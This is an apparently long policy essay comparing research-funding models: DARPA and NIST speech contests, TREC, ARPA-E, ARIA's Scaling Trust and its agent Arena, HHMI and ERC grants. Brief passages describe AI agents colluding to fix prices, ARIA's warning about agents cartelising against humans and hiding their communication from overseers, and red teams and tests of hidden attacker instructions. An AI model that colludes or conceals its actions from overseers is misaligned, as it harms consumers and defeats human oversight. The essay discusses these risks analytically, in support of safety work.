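For speech, the usual score is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, called the reference, and counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). If the reference has N words:

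word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose someone says "send the two trucks to the north gate before noon", which is 10 words, and the system writes "send two trunks to the north gate before the noon". The system dropped "the", replaced "trucks" with "trunks" and added "the" before "noon". Its error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. A system that adds enough words can score above 100%.

The measure is crude because it treats writing "south" for "north" and leaving out a "the" as equal errors, though only the first would send the trucks to the wrong gate. Researchers knew this, and some disliked the whole exercise. Liberman remembers a colleague complaining that it was "like being in first grade again". But anyone could apply the rule and get the same answer, which was not possible with the demonstrations that had annoyed Pierce.

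The shared data also removed an obstacle to research. Cieri, Liberman and colleagues (2022) recall in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* that the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes collections of speech and text, began in 1992 because researchers had too little data they could share. Netflix already owned the data for its prize, but DARPA had to pay for comparable data before it could hold a contest.

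### Who joined and how far error rates fell

The number of teams grew from two to seven in a year. DARPA brought company laboratories into the same contests as universities, and the format soon spread beyond the agency's own programmes. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs released MNIST, a set of handwritten digits based on NIST data, as a public test for computer vision researchers. Academic conferences began to run contests without DARPA or NIST, and companies later sponsored many of them.

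Accuracy improved unevenly. *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, an article in the trade magazine Speech Technology, reports that word error rates in NIST's tests of telephone conversations were still 25–30%, while rates on simpler problems were about a tenth of that. Liberman credits the method with steadily improving technology over three decades, but speech recognition had no comparison group. Over the same period, computers became faster and digital recordings more plentiful, and hidden Markov models depended on both. The contests probably helped researchers notice sooner that the statistical approach had become practical, though nobody has measured how much sooner.

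### What TREC was worth

A better estimate exists for text search, which means finding relevant documents in a large collection. In 1990–91 Wayne asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to help build a test collection for another DARPA programme. Harman suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare techniques. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992. TREC's collection had about 750,000 documents, while the largest in common use before then had about 12,000. Researchers also received a set of queries and a list of the documents relevant to each.

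NIST later commissioned an economic study of the programme. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, compared what happened with a hypothetical world without TREC. To do this, they used a survey method called contingent valuation, asking researchers how much value they got from TREC. The estimates are based on the 93 of 404 respondents who worked in the United States.

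The programme cost about $29 million between 1991 and 2009, in 2009 dollars. The benefits to respondents' organizations came to $105 million, or $153 million when the researchers extrapolated to organizations that had not answered. After discounting at 7% a year, because early costs weigh more than later benefits, they put the ratio at:

- $53.3 million / $15.9 million = 3.35 for respondents only
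- $80.7 million / $15.9 million = 5.07 with the extrapolation

The survey's 28 company respondents worked for firms that accounted for 58% of US corporate spending on search research. But nearly all 93 respondents had used TREC's test collections, and people tend to speak well of a free resource they have built a career on. They also had to guess what they would have done without it. The ratio is a reasonable sign that the programme paid for itself, but the estimate is too rough to justify two decimal places.

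Respondents also credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. This figure, which is not part of the ratio, looks too high. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search but told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, which covers most of that period. He said this was because its collections had not kept up with the size of the web.

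The answers about using TREC are more reliable, since people know whether they have used something. Three-quarters of the US respondents had published papers based on TREC data, and 71% had applied its evaluation methods to other collections. Two-thirds of the academics thought TREC had increased the number of graduate students in the subject, although this is their opinion rather than a count.

Rowe and colleagues also cite an experiment by Buckley, Singhal and Mitra (1997), who ran versions of search systems from several years on the original 1992 collection. Most systems had improved significantly. Keeping the test fixed matters because a system's score can also rise when the questions get easier. Multi-agent researchers will similarly need to keep old environments, and if possible old agents, in working order.

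TREC cost about $1.5 million a year on average. No single company had much reason to fund it, because that company would have paid the whole cost while its competitors shared the benefit. Even after inflation, the $10 million in the 2026 multi-agent call would pay for several years of a programme that size.

### Whether shared tests narrow a field

Koch and Peterson accept that research funded this way moved fast. They argue that this approach also narrowed AI until nearly everyone was building ever-larger neural networks, a state they call an "epistemic monoculture". If researchers win status by beating the best existing score, their safest choice is to make a small improvement to the best existing method. A completely different method will probably score worse at first, even if it has more potential.

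They support this with about 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI venues, published between 1993 and 2018. They searched for keywords linked to five approaches and estimated how quickly new papers on each appeared. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, mainly because graphics chips made it possible to train a much larger network. Papers on this approach, which became known as deep learning, began to increase rapidly in 2013. The number of new papers on the other approaches stayed roughly level while the whole field grew, so their share shrank.

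Early machine-learning papers often included a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the amount of training data and so favours methods that need little of it. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these curves, so many papers no longer reported this useful information. Larger networks were also harder to explain, and they needed more data and computing power than most universities had, so control of the research agenda moved towards large technology companies. That shift is a particular concern for a safety field that takes money from such companies.

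But the timing complicates the argument, because several families of methods competed for 25 years after DARPA's contests began in 1987 without any of them becoming dominant. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and say that narrowing also required cheap computing, huge datasets and companies willing to pay for both. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their work, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other. The counts of papers don't measure how well the neglected methods would have done with the same funding.

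Shared tests can also help unpopular ideas gain acceptance. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that it took striking results on a familiar test to overcome the stigma against deep learning. Much the same happened with hidden Markov models in 1987, and a review panel of linguists would probably have turned down both approaches.

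Other defenders concede most of the criticism and point to the results. On its page about *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems accepts that benchmarks have reinforced social biases and given large companies an advantage, but says they have undeniably driven progress. Church's point about the 1980s is also relevant, since the alternative to a narrow speech programme may have been no programme.

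The narrowing seems most likely when a field has a single score and one method can keep raising it with more money. TREC avoided part of the problem by adding separate contests, or tracks, for new tasks such as video, spam and legal documents. A safety funder could do the same and keep some money for work that no existing test would reward. It should also give little weight to small differences in score. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites evidence that a method's lead often depends on which test set researchers use, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains.

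### How managers at ARPA-E choose projects

The DARPA story depends heavily on one successful manager. The best evidence on programme managers in general comes from ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. Its managers, called programme directors, are technical experts who serve renewable three-year terms. Each designs a programme around a technical target and invites proposals. Unlike DARPA, ARPA-E also asks outside experts to score every full proposal, so researchers can compare a director's choices with those a panel would have made.

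Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, compared reviewers' scores with directors' choices for 1,216 proposals that the agency received between 2009 and 2015. Directors selected 31% of them. To measure how often directors overruled the reviewers, Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals in each programme by average score. In a battery programme with 74 proposals and 9 awards, for example, any winner ranked below ninth counted as "promoted". Of 165 finished projects, 55% were promoted. The figure would have been closer to 69% if directors had ignored the scores, so directors gave the reviewers some weight but not much.

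Directors also liked proposals that divided the reviewers. On a scale of 1 to 5, with 5 the best, they were more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 than one with three 3s, though both have the same average. A proposal's highest score predicted whether it was selected, while its lowest made no clear difference once the highest was known. Several directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the comments. This is close to what a funder would want if it worried that averaging scores would screen out unusual ideas.

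The promoted projects did about as well as the others on early results. Of all the finished projects, 45% had produced a publication, 42% a patent application and 32% some market activity, such as private investment or a new company. Three-quarters had at least one of these. But with about 91 promoted projects and 74 others, chance alone could produce a gap of around 13 percentage points in the share with at least one result, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in quality. The outcome data also stop in early 2016, which is very early for energy technology.

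A more informative comparison would be with the high-scoring proposals that lost their place to a promoted one, but nobody knows how those would have turned out. The paper also discloses that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies. Still, the result weakens the common fear that giving one person this much discretion leads to obviously worse projects.

Directors keep their discretion after making an award. In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) explain that staff can abandon a project, or shrink or expand its budget or timeline. Their 2024 data suggest that expansion outweighs cuts. The average finished project was planned for 2.2 years and ran for 2.7, and the average award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. These averages don't fit the popular image of managers who mainly cut off failing teams, though they can hide many cancellations.

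Evidence on the companies ARPA-E has funded is of mixed quality. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein discusses a *Nature Energy* study of start-ups and says that the agency's high-risk bets did no worse than less risky research. An ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew from university research the agency had funded. The omission may well matter, because much of the early work happens at universities.

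*An Assessment of ARPA-E*, the National Academies' 2017 review, modestly endorsed a model that several governments have copied. It singled out ARPA-E's leadership, the authority of its programme directors and its active management of projects, but added that these features do not ensure success and that their absence would not guarantee failure.

### Which conditions a young safety field meets

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, try to identify the conditions that suit the DARPA model. The agency needs administrative flexibility and programme directors with real authority to design programmes and to select and manage projects. The research should serve a mission and involve an early-stage technology, in an area where the existing system of firms and funders works badly. They describe the early stage with an S-curve, in which a technology typically improves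 slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. A manager's money can make the most difference near the start, before companies can see a return.

The speech contests add some practical requirements, including a usable score and a neutral scorer.

| Condition | Speech recognition in 1987 | Multi-agent safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A mission | Defence uses for speech technology | Preventing harm from interacting agents |
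| A sponsor that will use the result | The Department of Defense | Partly: governments and developers might adopt tests |
| An early-stage technology | Yes | Yes |
| A gap that firms leave open | Little shared data | Developers mostly test agents in isolation |
| A score that tracks the goal | Word error rate, crude but usable | Only for some harms |
| A neutral scorer | NIST | A role that government AI institutes could take on |
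| Expert managers | A few | Very few |

Multi-agent safety meets the general conditions fairly well, but progress in it is hard to score. A funder could count how often a simulated fishery collapses, much as NIST counted misrecognised words. But the skill that lets agents share a fishery also lets sellers collude to keep prices high, so a system that improves on a cooperation test may become more dangerous in a market. One score cannot cover both cases, so the field would need separate tasks from the start, including some that reward agents for refusing to cooperate.

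Agents also change the behaviour of the agents around them, a problem speech researchers never had because a recording stays the same whichever system transcribes it. Organizers could adapt the hidden test set by keeping a hidden group of partner agents, some cooperative and some hostile, and running every entry against the same group. They would have to refresh the group as models improve, while keeping the old one to measure progress. The UK agency ARIA is building a testbed called the Arena for its own multi-agent programme, which should soon provide some direct evidence on how well this kind of testing works.

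Finding managers may be just as hard. When an ARPA-E director has a conflict of interest over a proposal, another director takes it over, which is easy in an agency with many energy experts. In multi-agent safety, the person best able to run a programme and the obvious substitute have probably each worked with half of the applicants. A fixed term helps a little by limiting how long one manager controls the field's money.

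A funder should also be careful about generalizing from DARPA, because failed programmes attract fewer studies. Rowe and colleagues examined TREC after it had run for 18 years. Goldstein and Kearney note that most research on DARPA is qualitative and call their own work the first quantitative study of how individual discretion affects a research portfolio. A contest that nobody entered after the second year would leave no users to survey and few papers to count. DARPA's earlier AI funding was a disappointment that is unusually well documented, and its managers had just as much freedom as Wayne.

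## A programme manager in multi-agent safety: ARIA's Scaling Trust

In late 2025 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Scaling Trust, a DARPA-style programme on interacting AI agents. ARIA is a public body with its own Act of Parliament, and it had £800 million in funding as of 2024. By ARIA's account, the Act gives it a high degree of independence in deciding what to fund. Scaling Trust has £49.8 million and one director, Alex Obadia. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* overview says he co-founded Flashbots, a software company that works on the Ethereum blockchain. It is too early to judge the research, but ARIA has published its plans at several stages, so outsiders can already see what Obadia chose.

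Scaling Trust aims to build tools that let agents deal securely with other agents they have no reason to trust. For example, a patient's agent might prove one fact from a health record to a researcher's agent without handing over the record. Today this takes lawyers and specialist cryptographers, but ARIA wants agents to arrange it in seconds. The programme funds open-source tools, theory, and the Arena, a public competition in which different teams' agents interact.

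### What the director decides

Under ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026), the director, Obadia, runs the review, selects the projects and funds them as a portfolio. Experts inside and outside the agency comment on proposals, but only as advisers. ARIA also expects good proposals to be strong on some criteria and weak on others, so it has less reason than the NIH to rank them by average score.

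The director has limited discretion. Obadia must justify the selections inside the agency before they become final and stay out of decisions that involve a conflict of interest. ARIA also screens proposals for security risks and doesn't negotiate its standard terms.

After an award, the team and ARIA agree on milestones and meet at least once a quarter. If a project no longer seems worth continuing, ARIA promises to end it through a shared decision and "without surprise". The amount of progress ARIA expects depends on the team's track. It will judge tooling teams by their rank in the Arena, their running costs and the number of outside organizations that adopt their tools. It sets no standard metrics for theorists, because it thinks short-term targets would do them more harm than good.

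### Seven months from thesis to grants

ARIA calls a programme's founding document a thesis. It sets out what the director wants to achieve and invites criticism.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13–14 October 2025 | Workshop with outside experts |
| 17 November 2025 | First thesis |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | 14 short discovery projects |
| 10 February 2026 | Second thesis; call for proposals opens |
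| 24 March 2026 | Call closes |
| 1 May 2026 | Planned date for decisions |
| 12 June 2026 | Planned deadline for signing grants |
| 4 September 2026 | Rolling call opens, with quarterly decisions |

On this timetable, ARIA went from first thesis to funded teams in just under seven months, and from opening the call to funded teams in four. It may have taken longer, since ARIA's list of projects has no start dates. The planned review took just over five weeks, compared with eight to ten for the Alignment Project. ARIA achieved some of this speed by putting more of the burden on applicants. It required a detailed proposal from everyone and gave unsuccessful applicants no feedback, while the Alignment Project first asked for a short statement.

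ARIA gave out its first funding much faster. Its *Scaling Trust* discovery page lists 14 small projects that started within weeks of the thesis. Some explored how the Arena might work, and others looked at physical security or ran community events. Three of the project leaders, Martin Kleppmann, Davide Crapis and Samuele Marro, later won tooling grants in the main call.

This is a sensible way to choose people in a field with few track records. A director can learn more from three months of someone's work than from a proposal, and loses little if the choice is wrong. It also favours people who were already in touch with ARIA in the autumn of 2025. The number of applicants would help show how large that advantage was, but ARIA's list of winners doesn't include it.

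The rolling call gives everyone else another chance. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing gives 31 October 2026 as the first cut-off and 30 November as the decision date, with both repeating every three months. ARIA can decide to fund nobody in a given quarter, but researchers who miss one deadline know when the next will come, unlike the Alignment Project's unsuccessful applicants. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* FAQ, it can also pay individuals who have no university or company behind them, which should help newcomers.

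### Twelve weeks to change the research agenda

The first thesis, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* version 1.0, had three pillars of theory. Formal AI security would define what it means for an AI system to be secure and prove when a system meets the definition. "Nature" cryptography would base security on physical and biological properties, for instance to check that a sensor reading is authentic. Agentic game theory would use machine learning to find nearly optimal strategies in real-world games, much as AlphaFold exploited regularities in proteins to predict their shapes.

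Twelve weeks later, the second version, ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), dropped game theory as a core pillar and moved the old text to an appendix. The new pillar was "Foundations of Generative Security", the study of how agents could write security protocols on demand and prove that they work. Parts of this had previously come under formal AI security. ARIA attributed the revisions to conversations and further thought, but did not explain this particular change.

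The February call offered roughly £2 million to £3 million for a research centre in each of the three pillars. If game theory had remained a pillar, the call would presumably have offered a centre for it too.

There is a reasonable case for the decision. The game theory pillar consisted of a few broad questions, including whether a system that finds optimal strategies would be too dangerous to release. Work on the subject also continued. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes Marro's discovery project, which studied whether agents can design, negotiate and follow game-theoretic protocols, and Marro's tooling grant is for automated protocol design. The new pillar also includes a theory of how agents negotiate over security.

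The argument against a call with no pillar for game theorists is that it gives them less reason to apply, though they are probably among the cheapest researchers to attract. Game theory also helps explain how agents can overfish a lake or fix prices while following every security rule.

The agenda reflects the backgrounds of the people who wrote it. Obadia has a background in blockchain software and an interest in quantum cryptography. Nicola Greco, the programme's technical adviser and co-author of both versions, is a cryptography researcher. They consulted widely and thank Lewis Hammond, the first author of the report on multi-agent risks. But a director with a background in fisheries economics or competition law would probably have written a different thesis.

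### More tools and less theory than planned

The first awards also departed from the plan. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists seven tooling projects and mentions two theory teams.

| Type of team | Planned in February 2026 | First cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | 4–6 | 7 |
| Research centres | 3 | None; ARIA is still seeking all three |
| Smaller theory projects | 4–12 | 2 |

Despite its name, the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure is a tooling project, not one of the three research centres. The two theory teams are studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself and how models could learn to produce checkable proofs of their answers.

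The gap in money is probably larger than the gap in numbers. The planned centres would have cost £6 million to £9 million and the smaller theory projects £0.4 million to £3.6 million, for a total of £6.4 million to £12.6 million. If the two theory teams each received a grant in the call's suggested range for small projects, £100,000 to £300,000, they got at most £600,000 between them.

Perhaps the theory proposals were weak, or Obadia and the reviewers found tools easier to judge. Holding back the money is better than funding centres nobody believes in, and a programme manager can hold money back more easily than the NIH can. But it leaves the programme short of theory, which ARIA considers essential. ARIA warned in the call that "empirical iteration without theory is guesswork".

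### How the Arena should work

The Arena will be Scaling Trust's version of the common task that DARPA used for speech. The call distinguishes benchmarks, which a team can run alone on its own computers, from challenges, in which agents from different teams interact live. In a challenge, each agent gets a task and a set of security policies, such as a ban on revealing certain data. Ordinary entrants try to complete the task without breaking their policies, while red teams try only to make other agents break theirs.

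One possible challenge gives each agent a private list. The agents earn points for finding the items their lists have in common, but lose points if any agent learns more than that. Cryptographers already have a protocol for this problem. The organizers wouldn't tell entrants to use it, because the challenge would test whether agents can discover that they need one.

ARIA plans to report two main scores, one for utility (completing tasks) and one for security (following the policies). Either score alone would be misleading. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026) for an Arena partner notes that an agent that never talks to anyone leaks nothing but is useless. The initial prize pool is £8 million, with £250,000 set aside each quarter and a £1 million grand prize each season. Winners must publish their agents as open-source software before they can collect their prizes.

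In March 2026 ARIA set aside about £10 million over three years to build and run the Arena. If that and the prizes both come out of the programme's budget, together they take up 36% of it. The Arena's cost of about £3.3 million a year is well above that of TREC, the NIST text-search contests, even allowing for inflation. ARIA's task is also harder, because it has to run live competitions between agents and protect the platform from entrants who may attack it.

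The Arena is late, and its design has changed. The partner request gave a planned launch date of October 2026 and suggested starting with a digital version, then adding robots and other hardware. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* Arena page now describes a physical space in the UK where agents will run organizations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects it to open in early 2027. An initial specification is out for comment.

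The delay weakens the plan for judging tools. Tooling grants last three to twelve months. A six-month grant signed in June 2026 would end before the Arena opens, and a twelve-month grant would leave only a few months for testing. ARIA wants to decide in mid-2027 which teams deserve more money, so it may have to rely on the results of a single season or on other evidence.

### Why the other entrants affect the score

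In the Arena, unlike in DARPA's speech contests, a team's score could change just because other teams entered.

Suppose three selling agents compete in pairs. Agent A checks every claim before it trades, agent B cheats, and agent C trusts everyone and trades quickly. A beats B by catching the cheating, B beats C by exploiting its trust, and C beats A because it spends nothing on checks and can charge less. A win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, and identical agents draw.

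| Entrants | A's points | Each B's points | Each C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 |
| One A, three Bs, one C | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| One A, one B, three Cs | 1 out of 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 out of 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 out of 4 |

With one of each, all three tie. If two more teams enter copies of B, A wins, because it beats all three Bs and loses only to C. If they enter copies of C instead, A comes last. The A agent is identical in all three contests, so which agent is best depends on the opponents.

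Arena entrants are likely to copy each other's agents. ARIA is paying tooling teams to build basic agents as templates for other entrants, and anyone can reuse a winning agent once its makers publish it. Both policies should help methods spread, but they could also change the mix of opponents a lot from one season to the next. ARIA's planned measures for tooling teams include their rank and whether they improve faster than the Arena average, both of which depend on who else enters.

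ARIA plans to enter its own baseline agent and baseline red team, which could serve as fixed opponents if it keeps them unchanged. It would also need to keep some challenges the same, although it reserves the right to add or retire challenges every quarter.

Earlier tests dealt with the same difficulty. Melting Pot, which DeepMind researchers released in 2021, tests agents alongside background agents they never met in training. Agents that have only learned to work with copies of themselves tend to do badly. The 2024 Concordia contest took a similar approach to cooperation among language-model agents, and ARIA's partner request cites it for testing agents with both familiar and unfamiliar partners.

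Newer tests cover other parts of the problem. Vending-Bench Arena, from Andon Labs, lets agents bargain, coordinate and collude in a shared economy, and Game Arena has models play strategic games against each other repeatedly. AgentDojo tests whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. The results of these tests can't easily be compared. ARIA would contribute by measuring usefulness and security together among live opponents, and at least one of the builders, its partner Andon Labs, has done something similar before.

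### What the prizes leave out

An agent could score well on both utility and security and still harm people outside the transaction. Suppose two selling agents buy stock at £8 and would normally compete the price down to £9. If both learn to keep it at £12, their businesses do better. Neither leaks data or breaks a policy, but customers pay £3 more for each item. The Arena would reward this pricing unless the organizers wrote a rule against it or counted the customers' losses.

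ARIA's second thesis warns that teaching agents cryptography might help them to "collude and cartelise against humans". It also lists hidden communication, which conceals agents' actions from overseers, among the new abilities agents bring to their dealings with each other. ARIA plans an independent safety committee for the Arena and wants to publish transcripts, so other researchers could look for collusion even if no prize depends on it. But entrants will focus on whatever the organizers score, because the scores decide who wins the prize money.

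ARIA states in the Scaling Trust FAQ that "this is not an AI safety programme" and that proposals too focused on safety will be at a disadvantage. The programme mostly uses "trust" in the cybersecurity sense, though it welcomes work on the behaviour of large groups of agents. This focus makes sense for a programme with three years and a single director. But a field that relied on Scaling Trust for most of its tests would learn more about data leaks and broken agreements than about cartels or accidents that no agent intended.

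### How Safeguarded AI changed course

ARIA has already redirected a larger programme, the £59 million Safeguarded AI, which began with mathematical tools for proving that AI systems are safe. Its early theory teams had to create languages for describing the world and specifying what counts as safe, so that others could later check AI systems against these descriptions. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still describes that task, but the programme's stated focus has moved from checking AI systems to using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer and physical systems.

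The programme is directing new money to its new aim through a rolling call for cybersecurity. ARIA (2026) supports the case for this work with events from November 2025 to April 2026, including an AI system's discovery of 12 flaws in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, and Anthropic's project to secure critical software. A funder with a fixed list of five-year projects would have struggled to respond so quickly. Much of the earlier mathematics may still be useful, since verifying a power grid also requires a precise description of how it should behave.

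Redirecting a programme is hard on people who joined to work on the original goal. At least seven of the programme's projects are now closed, including work on the learning theory of AI safety. ARIA's list doesn't distinguish projects that finished on schedule from those it stopped, so it's unclear how many teams lost funding because of the change. ARIA could settle this by publishing the planned and actual end dates and what the researchers did next. If many of them left the field, the programme may have gained speed by giving up people it had spent two years attracting.

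The change also affects Scaling Trust, because its FAQ directs applicants whose proposals are too focused on safety to Safeguarded AI. Safeguarded AI's open call is now about cybersecurity, so a researcher who wants to study price-fixing agents may not fit well in either programme.

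## Funding people instead of projects: the Howard Hughes comparison

A researcher who joined Safeguarded AI for its original goal had little say when ARIA changed that goal. Under a people-based grant, the researcher decides when to change direction and keeps the funding. The best-known evidence for this approach comes from American biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with similar scientists who relied on the NIH, and concluded that an HHMI appointment nearly doubled a scientist's output of very highly cited papers. That figure is probably too high, but the study is the most careful comparison of the two kinds of funding.

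### Two contracts for biologists

HHMI is a non-profit medical research organization that was spending almost $700 million a year at the time of the study. Its investigators stay at their universities, where each typically runs a group of 10 to 25 people.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the money is for | A described project | The scientist's research in general |
| Length | Typically three to five years | Usually five years, and usually renewed at least once |
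| First review | As strict as later ones | Lenient |
| What reviewers ask for | A detailed plan, often with early results | Five papers, a short plan and an oral defence |
| After a refusal to renew | The money stops | Two more years of support while the laboratory winds down |

Investigators published 29 papers on average in their first five years, so a limit of five papers lets them leave their failures out.

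The reasoning behind this contract comes from a model by Manso. New approaches usually look worse than familiar ones for the first few years, so researchers who could lose their funding after a bad start will stick to what they know. A funder that wants exploration should therefore tolerate early failure and reward later success, which also discourages coasting. The funder has to keep this promise even when dropping someone early would save money.

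HHMI seems to have kept its promise. It ended 15.5% of appointments after the first term and 28.3% after the second. Scientists' recent papers predicted who kept their appointments at the second review but not at the first. However, only about 11 people lost their appointments at the first review, so the sample could have been too small to show a modest link between papers and renewal.

### How the study matched scientists

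HHMI investigators are already exceptional when they are appointed, so average NIH grantees would make a poor comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The prizes were small, about a third of a typical R01, so the winners still needed NIH money.

The groups were not equal to begin with. Before the appointments, the average HHMI investigator had 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, and the average prize winner had 3.7. The researchers therefore estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from publications, NIH funding and personal details, and gave more weight to prize winners who looked like HHMI material. Each one counted in proportion to the odds of appointment:

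- a 50% chance gives a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1
- a 10% chance gives a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11

The first scientist counts nine times as much as the second. The researchers dropped four investigators who had no comparable prize winner and 45 prize winners who had almost no chance of appointment, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date. This removes fixed differences between the groups, such as a steady gap in talent.

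The table converts their estimates into percentages.

| Comparison | All papers | Top 5% by citations | Top 1% by citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between groups, ignoring selection | +52% | +108% | +162% |
| Change over time, unweighted | +19% | +34% | +44% |
| Change over time, weighted | +39% | +55% | +97% |

Azoulay and colleagues prefer the last row. Its final figure, which they sometimes round to 96%, is the one people quote, but it is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215%, which includes the 44% from the unweighted comparison. Still, in all three rows, the effect is largest for the most cited papers.

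The HHMI investigators' gains also took four or five years to appear. For the first three years after appointment, the two groups' output was about the same, so a funder that reviewed the programme at that point would have seen no benefit.

### Failures and new topics

If HHMI investigators take more risks, they should also fail more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a flop if it ranked below the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. Investigators had 35% more flops than the prize winners. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign of riskier research, because merely picking stars would not explain the extra flops.

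But the investigators also wrote more papers overall, between 25% and 39% more in the adjusted estimates. Much of the increase in flops could come from writing more. A second measure, the number of papers in the bottom quarter by citations, also went up, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

The evidence on new topics is somewhat better. It uses the standard keywords that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biology papers. On average, 8.5% of HHMI investigators' later keywords had appeared in their earlier work, compared with 10.4% for prize winners, and the difference remained after adjustment. Investigators also used slightly newer keywords, though this result was not statistically clear in the unweighted comparison over time.

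A determined scientist can pursue a risky idea on an ordinary grant. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects, and reviewers advised him to drop the third, on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. He said his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't produced strong results in time. HHMI's contract is meant to let scientists take such risks without endangering their laboratories.

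### What selection and money might explain

The science blog Nintil examined the study closely and was not persuaded that the appointment had caused a 96% increase. Its main objection is that HHMI may have picked better scientists in ways the matching did not capture. It also notes that the estimated increase is less than half as large without the weighting. Azoulay and colleagues used weights because they found that HHMI tended to appoint people after an unusually productive few years. Such runs rarely last, so a simple before-and-after comparison could understate the benefit. Weighting deals with this by comparing investigators with prize winners who had similar runs.

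Nintil suggests, however, that similar track records can have different causes, and that some of the heavily weighted prize winners may just have been lucky. HHMI's panel studied each finalist's work and plans in depth, so it could probably tell luck from ability better than a statistical model could. The lucky scientists' output would then fall while that of HHMI's choices held up, and the weighted estimate would wrongly include the difference in the effect of the appointment. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline afterwards, which fits this account. The model also explained only about 16% of HHMI's choice, on a rough measure of fit.

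Both arguments are plausible, and the data can't show which bias is larger. The appointment probably helped, but a funder should plan on an effect closer to 44% than 97%, and even the 44% might partly reflect hidden selection.

HHMI investigators got generous budgets as well as a different contract, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH grantees did. They may also have attracted better students. The 73 investigators trained 83 later winners of early-career prizes, while the 393 prize winners in the comparison group trained 90. Prestige seems to matter less, since Azoulay, Stuart and Wang found that an appointment gave only a small, brief boost to citations of papers the scientist had already published.

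Some of the contrast is also out of date. The NIH data go back to 1970, when three-year grants were common, but by Nintil's count fewer than one R01 in ten now runs for three years or less. The study covers only a very narrow elite. Nintil estimates that HHMI has about 250 investigators, while NIH funds perhaps 300,000 researchers.

The NIH has tried a similar approach with its Director's Pioneer Award, which gives a scientist about $700,000 a year for five years based on a short outline. An evaluation that Nintil summarizes compared 35 winners with finalists, matched R01 grantees and HHMI investigators, and 94 experts rated 1,923 papers. They rated the winners' work well above that of the matched grantees and a little below that of the HHMI investigators. But spending the same amount on ordinary R01 grants would have produced about twice as many papers and, in most simulated portfolios,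 more total citations. Which programme did better depends on how much a funder values a few outstanding papers over many useful ones.

About 80% of the unsuccessful Pioneer applicants pursued their idea at least in part, with other grants or without funding. The award was supposed to pay for research that would not otherwise happen, but much of that research evidently would have happened anyway.

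### European Research Council grants

European Research Council (ERC) grants allow a larger test with a better comparison group. These five-year grants are a hybrid, because panels judge both the researcher and the proposed project. About 30% of proposals reach the second stage, where panels rank them, and the ERC funds roughly the top half of those.

Ghirelli, Havari and colleagues (2023), in *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant*, followed 3,683 winners and 3,094 rejected finalists who applied between 2007 and 2013. They compared applicants just above and just below the funding line, and found that winning made no significant difference over nine years to the number of papers, publications in top journals or citations. The only exception was in physics, among applicants for Starting Grants, which go to younger researchers.

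The researchers excluded rejected finalists who later won an ERC grant, which probably removed some of the strongest people from the comparison group. That should have made the grant look better, yet they still found no clear benefit at the funding cutoff.

This doesn't prove that the effect was zero. For Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, the same method puts winners about 20 papers behind losers before the grant started, with a standard error of 15. An estimate that noisy could miss a useful effect. The estimate for Starting Grants is much more precise, with a corresponding standard error of about 2 papers.

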